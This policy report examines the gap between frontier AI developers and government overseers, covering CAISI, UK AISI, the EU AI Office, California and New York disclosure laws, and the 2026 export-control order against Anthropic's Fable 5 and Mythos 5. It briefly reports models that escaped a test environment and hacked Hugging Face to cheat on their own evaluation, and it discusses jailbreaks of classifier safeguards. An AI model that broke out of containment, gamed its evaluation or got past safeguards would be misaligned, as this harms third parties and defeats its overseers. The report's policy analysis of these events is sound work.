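# The oversight gap in frontier AI and ad hoc government intervention

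## What governments can and cannot see of frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, most of them American, build these models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in the lead. Governments have to judge whether a new model is dangerous, for instance because it could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and they depend on the company that built it for most of the information they need. The oversight gap is the difference between what developers know about their models and can do with them, and what public bodies can find out, judge and act on.

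A government that knows little about frontier AI can overreact, imposing restrictions that do more harm than they prevent, or underreact, doing less than the danger justifies. In the United States, this oversight gap became a political issue in June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable. Many critics saw the order as an ad hoc intervention, meaning government action on a particular model or company without a standard or procedure set beforehand.

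### From training to release

Development begins with training, in which the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those in later rounds. During training, the developer can test successive copies of the model and watch abilities appear. Outsiders can follow little beyond chip purchases and data centre construction.

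The developer then runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. It can test a version without safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as filters on requests and answers. It can separately measure how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a safeguard. Someone who later tests the public version cannot easily tell whether the model lacks an ability or the safeguards are blocking it.

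Developers often use a model inside the company before anyone outside has access to it. This is called internal deployment, and it also covers models that are never released publicly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how much it can differ from the product that customers get. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The model may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Staff with the right permissions can change its standing instructions, and one model can call on others with little human supervision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. Developers learn from internal use how a model behaves over long tasks with real permissions, which is hard to learn from a short test. Kwon and Casper also stress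 that a model used internally to design experiments and write code for its successor affects what the public gets next, and how soon.

Some developers give outside testers access to a model before releasing it. Testers in the government bodies described below rely on this pre-release access. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides which version they get and for how long. It is hard to determine how much such testing can establish.

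Once a model is released, regulators begin to get evidence about it whether or not the developer wants them to, though the developer still holds the usage logs. Users complain, academics test the model, competitors run comparisons and journalists write about its failures.

Two incidents in July 2026 showed how much can happen short of that point. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in other companies' software to reach the internet, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did it to cheat on their own evaluation. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced days later that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing.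 In each case, a company's testing harmed third parties, and the public explanation of the models' behaviour came from that company.

### Five parts of the gap

The oversight gap has five parts: information, expertise, money and computing power, time, and legal authority. They overlap, but fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, American AI companies keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret for competitive reasons, and what becomes public circulates more among specialists than among government departments. Policymakers get few briefings, and those they get tend to be general and sanitised. IFP lists as unanswered whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit. IFP is arguing for a bigger public evaluator, so it has reason to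 emphasise the government's ignorance, but this example is still telling because it concerns the government's own systems.

A government's AI expertise depends partly on what it can pay. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* compares federal pay limits with industry pay. In 2025 the General Schedule, which covers nearly all technical staff, topped out at $195,200. The Executive Schedule, which covers a small number of senior posts, topped out at $250,600, and bonuses cannot raise an ordinary employee's pay above that amount unless the government's personnel office grants an exception. The median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000, over two and a half times the General Schedule maximum, according to Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from employees. That figure is rougher than the federal ones, but no plausible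 correction would close the gap. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which would cost some of them more than the salary cut.

Pay explains only part of the difficulty governments have in hiring AI specialists. US federal agencies have a fast-track authority for hiring them, valid through 2028. The institute says that choosing candidates has become easier but attracting them has not. Yet the US Tech Force, a federal programme for one- and two-year technical posts, drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Pay limits seem to restrict how many people with frontier experience a government can hire, and probably how long they stay, more than they prevent such hiring altogether.

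A tester's money and computing power affect what it can see. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, warned that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing the tester pays for. It wrote in a briefing, quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." An agency with a small budget may therefore run a sound test and get a reassuring result that is wrong. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre CAISI, had about $15 million in 2026. IFP puts the midpoint for the full yearly cost of one technical employee at around $350,000. At that rate, the whole budget would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers.

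Governments can be late to gain access to AI models and the power to enforce rules on them, and the models can change between reports. IFP notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends American critical infrastructure, still did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, but the powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may have changed substantially, though no single step was large enough to trigger a disclosure under criteria the company wrote itself.

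Legal authority decides whether a public body may ask at all, and whether anyone must answer. Here the three main institutions differ most.

### CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department gave it its present role and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By late 2026, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had begun to call it CAISSI. NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. The centre's $15 million came from a $10 million appropriation and about half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

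*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares CAISI with its British counterpart, UK AISI. UK AISI has almost six times the funding, which would be about $90 million, and more than three times the staff. IFP finds a larger gap when it adjusts for the size of the two governments, calculating that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to this work as Britain does. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, reports that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

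UK AISI and CAISI differ less in legal power than in size, and neither can compel a company to hand over a model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that Britain set up its institute but passed no law on frontier development, and that a government that came in promising one in 2024 had not produced it a year later. Transformer still considers UK AISI the more influential body. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI has strong staff too, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but no company or other federal agency is legally required to listen to them. No statute establishes CAISI either, which leaves it exposed to the administration of the day. In April 2026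 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing model assessments.

Transformer notes that the reports OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that CAISI found less, but it may have given the companies findings that they did not publish. The stop on publication also did not last for every kind of model. NIST later listed CAISI work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, so CAISI can test some Chinese models without an agreement with the developer, but it has to wait for an invitation to test closed American ones.

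The AI Office of the European Commission has the legal authority that the other two lack. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists its powers over providers of general-purpose models in order of severity. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's API or source code. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to reduce a risk or, at the extreme, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but the text of Article 101, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the higher maximum to those refusals too.

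None of this amounts to licensing, which would require government approval before a model is released. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogue with companies the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Until August 2026 the Commission had only dialogue, so Anthropic's offer of Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency before that date was voluntary.

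Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers whose models could pose systemic risks, the Act's term for dangers of large-scale harm. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright.

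The office's weak point is staffing. It employs more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of whom have technical backgrounds, according to the parliamentary reply covered in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early and active enforcement, said about 35 people work on enforcement in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission then announced another 38 posts, by McNeil's account. These counts cover slightly different groups, and the new posts may overlap with some of the older figures, but either way a few dozen people supervise the whole industry's most capable models.

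### What California and New York make developers disclose

No US federal statute requires developers to report on their frontier models, so the main duties come from two state laws. California's SB 53 places its heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws have identical requirements for published frameworks and transparency reports, so they differ in what information the state receives directly.

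| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York |
| Public framework for managing catastrophic risk | Yes, with a yearly review | Same content |
| Public transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same content |
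| Internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential quarterly summaries |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Report within 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle the gravest risks | None |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

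In the framework, the company explains how it sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages risks from its own internal use. The transparency report accompanies a release and summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but it has to describe and justify what it removed and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This makes the summaries somewhat more credible even though nobody checks them. The law does not require a third-party audit, which is a check of a developer's models or safety practices by a body that is neither the developer nor the government. It only requires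 the company to explain in its framework how it uses third parties.

The thresholds for reporting are high. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, and this can include property damage above $1 billion with nobody hurt. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face injured nobody and did less than $1 billion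 in damage, the developer would therefore have to report it only if it fit the deception category. The statute also has no severity scale, meaning an agreed method of scoring how serious a reported problem is, and no response ladder that sets in advance what action each severity level triggers. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the statute leaves open what it does after that.

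Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that New York's disclosure statement gives a company's identity, contact details and, if the company is privately held, its ownership, and that large developers share the administrative cost. The statement does not list the company's models.

### Systems that regulators do not know exist

Kwon and Casper's argument centres on the difference between knowing a company and knowing its models. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then demands information about it, assesses whether it complies with the rules, and enforces them. They argue that this process fails at the first step for a model used only inside the company. To establish jurisdiction, the regulator needs to know how much computing went into training, what the model can do and what the company uses it for,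 but it has no power to demand that information until it has jurisdiction.

Their clearest example is a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, formally giving it deeper access than any American agency has today. But to make a request, officials would need to know whom to ask and about what. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules, applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. A company could run a very capable system internally for years, in breach of its duty to take part, and the government would find out only through a whistleblower or an eventual release.

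The state laws give governments a partial view of frontier AI. Both explicitly cover internal use and require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". Both require summaries but not the underlying test data. Incident reports cover failures but not ordinary operation, so regulators have no baseline for recognizing an early warning.

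European law provides a stronger but uncertain basis for oversight. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering most internal use, since it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only those built solely for scientific research. They note that these boundaries are untested, and that a company must report in detail on a model's abilities only when it places the model on the market. By October 2026, the Commission was looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

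Regulators could probably find out which models exist more easily than the paper suggests. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and they are well known in the field. A regulator with a general power to request information could make a standing request that each company list every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whether or not it has been released. The EU already has a similar rule. According to the European Commission, a company must notify it once the company knows that a model under development belongs among the most advanced. Such a rule would let regulators know which models exist, provided the law clearly covered internal models and penalized false answers. It would do less about two other problems that Kwon and Casper raise: models change after companies report them, and the regulator has no independent way to check the answers.

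### Secrecy and lack of expertise

A government may fail to understand a model because the developer has not shared some information, or because the government could not use that information if it had it. Disclosure solves the first problem, and a legal duty to disclose, backed by a penalty, can make developers reveal unknown internal models, unreported break-ins and withheld test results.

Disclosure alone does not meet the second condition. Even if a company handed over everything that the federal bill mentions, including code and weights, an agency would still need engineers who can run the model and a computing budget large enough to test its limits. UK AISI's warning about low-budget tests applies even to an agency with full access, because the result depends partly on how much the tester spends. The agency may also lack experienced judgment. A summary that calls a risk low may rest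 on thorough testing or on a few weak attempts, and it takes someone who has run such tests to tell which.

The two shortages also affect different agencies. UK AISI has many staff but relies on companies' consent, so a company could refuse it access to its next model. CAISI also depends on consent and has far less money. The EU AI Office can compel companies to answer its questions but has few people to review the answers. Its August questionnaires went to more than 30 companies, and by Touzet's figure about 35 people work on enforcement, or roughly one official per company. If all 38 of the new posts are additional to those 35, there would be about two per company.

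## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the limits on GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Congress had passed no law on releasing frontier models. The Commerce Department used export control law against Anthropic, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's release.

### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026. The model could find unknown vulnerabilities in software, including open-source code that human experts had examined for decades, and could combine several of them into a working attack on its own. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through its Glasswing programme, it first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software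 before attackers had similar tools. It then added about 40 software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

Foreign governments and businesses wanted access too. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, the longer list damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The White House also told the news site Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that it first threatened export controls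 a couple of weeks before the order, when it learned that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Officials were therefore considering export controls before anyone had reported a jailbreak of Fable.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. He had delayed an earlier version, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the final version as slimmed down.

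*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA would use the test results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to those partners. The order sets no interval before public release, though news reports often describe the 30 days that way.

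The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing budgets. A voluntary scheme can also miss a model whose developer declines to take part.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official later described this as a bar on mandatory licensing. The wording is narrower, since it says only that this section does not create such a power. A separate clause preserves the authority that other laws give to federal agencies, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Another says that the order creates no right enforceable in court.

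### Release and withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and went on general release.

One of Fable's main safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and stop the model from answering when a request looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, to leave a safety margin (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only the harmless work inside that margin, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them.

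According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the release, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. Other sources said in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the executive order. If so, the test had no procedure to follow, since the agencies still had more than seven weeks to write one.

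Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call scheduled to discuss something else. By Herrera and Nolan's account, officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

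On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, access to either model. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties.

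The order's terms restricted only foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so the company cut off everyone. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline worldwide, including for the American security teams that used them to find flaws.

### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually publishes a list of controlled items.

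BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which notifies the company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule requires, and that BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, confirmed to a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review. He said that the law did not require it.

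The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

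The letter covers foreigners inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents, but it covered many of Anthropic's own researchers.

These rules were written for things that change hands, and it is disputed whether they cover a model used over the internet. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the model's weights stay on servers in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that access to a capability crosses the border without possession of the technology.

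The government first has to show that the model is a controlled item. In the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not specify that item. The firm also says this would be the first time Commerce has treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule would have controlled weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

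The government also has to show that letting someone use a model "releases" it to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this a considerable stretch. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

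Commerce could reply that people can copy a model by using it. In distillation, a competitor sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay argues that if providing object code is not a release even though someone could reconstruct the source code from it, ordinary use of a model should not be a release just because someone could distill the model.

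Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that an individual answer could count as technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer, but it covers only dangerous answers. To justify banning all foreign use on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

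Another weakness is that the letter applied to every foreign national, whereas the military-intelligence provision applies to named countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter and its legal citations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The critics have the better argument, at least on remote use, because they can cite BIS's own published opinions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

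### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration's fullest public account came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and was previously the White House's AI czar. His post of 13 June appears in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks argued that a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable was serious by any reasonable definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He denied that the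 controls were linked to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration, including one over military use of its models.

Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration involving a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Its 12 June statement said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no specifics about the concern. A source close to the company told FOX Business that it never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A senior official told the same outlet that the company had been reckless and had not taken the request seriously enough.

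The two accounts of the alleged refusal may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic fixed the problem with a newly trained classifier, which it announced 18 days later. If officials offered a choice between fixing and withdrawing the model, withdrawal was the only option Anthropic could complete within a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic kept Fable online until the letter arrived, so it could have refused to withdraw the model without refusing to fix it.

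The disagreement over severity is harder to settle. On 30 June Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company's 12 June statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. Anthropic then tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also said that all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

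This is good evidence that the specific results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new, since an attacker who lost access to Fable could have got them from a model the government had not restricted. It is weaker evidence about how much more of Mythos's ability the same method might unlock, which was what worried officials most. Anthropic says the method reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. But a comparison of the reported results cannot establish that, and the company did not publish the data, the number of attempts each model needed or Amazon's report.

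Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders normally need, and that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Her opinion is the closest thing to an outside review, although Anthropic showed her the report.

Much of the rest has no independent public record:

- **Amazon's findings.** Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government, and what the public knows of the report comes from Anthropic, Moussouris and unnamed sources.
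- **The calls of 12 June.** Unnamed people on each side described them to reporters. Sacks introduced his own version as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is second-hand.
- **The government's technical assessment.** Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to CAISI, which the administration stopped from publishing model assessments that same month.
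- **CAISI's opinion.** According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they already thought so on 12 June, the order is hard to explain, but Anthropic does not say when they reached that view.
- **Chinese access.** One unnamed source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

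The public evidence better supports Anthropic's account of the jailbreak's severity, mainly because the government published nothing to counter it. Classified evidence could change this assessment.

### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but by 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Lutnick then eased the order in stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the controls. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

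On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of the risks they "now presented". Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and the system passed the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8.

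Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to supply computing power for government tests. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a severity scale for jailbreaks. FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which of the changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The government stayed involved after the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

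### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the model would go to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked for this. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Altman also spoke that day to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

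OpenAI began the preview on 26 June with about 20 organisations, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes as government-approved. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026) that it shared customers' names with the government and received feedback. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that officials decided case by case and that their criteria were unclear.

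OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that in tests on the code of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The company agreed to the limited release as the quickest way to get to a wide release, but it objected to making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

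The restriction lasted about two weeks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a general release for 9 July. When Axios described this as the administration lifting its restrictions, a White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". A week earlier, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

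The official was right that no legal order bound OpenAI, but refusing to cooperate would have carried an obvious risk. By the time Altman told his staff about the limited release, the government had already shown what it could do to a company that resisted. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. In July, when asked how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler said that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's pathway.

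Altman called the experience "a very productive process" on CNBC, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. It was less disruptive than the Anthropic order because nobody lost a model they were already using.

### What neither company had

Officials treated Mythos as the level at which a model became a national security matter, but they did not publish a definition of that level. Government and industry had also not agreed on how serious a jailbreak had to be before anyone acted. A source told Axios that a shared way of assessing severity might have avoided the export controls altogether. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had evaluated all models against the same standard and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*,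 2026). Because the executive order's benchmarks are classified, they would not have provided a public answer, and the administration has kept the framework due in August unpublished.

The letter to Anthropic cited legal provisions but gave no facts about what the models had done. The House members asked for the facts and tests behind the claimed military-intelligence risk. In OpenAI's case, the government cited security concerns but did not publicly explain why some customers could have the model and others could not.

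Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice of the order. By the company's account, the government had raised no objection to the release that preceded it. OpenAI had more warning because it had been discussing GPT-5.6 with officials since before the Anthropic order, but no rule specified when a request might come or how long a restriction could last. Altman could tell his staff only that he hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

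In response to the order, Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. The House members had to ask what criteria Commerce would use to grant a licence or lift the order, and who in the administration would decide. OpenAI had even less to appeal against, since the White House maintained that it had made no decision. Any organisation that OpenAI proposed for the preview and the government turned down was in the same position.

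## Does missing knowledge lead to abrupt intervention?

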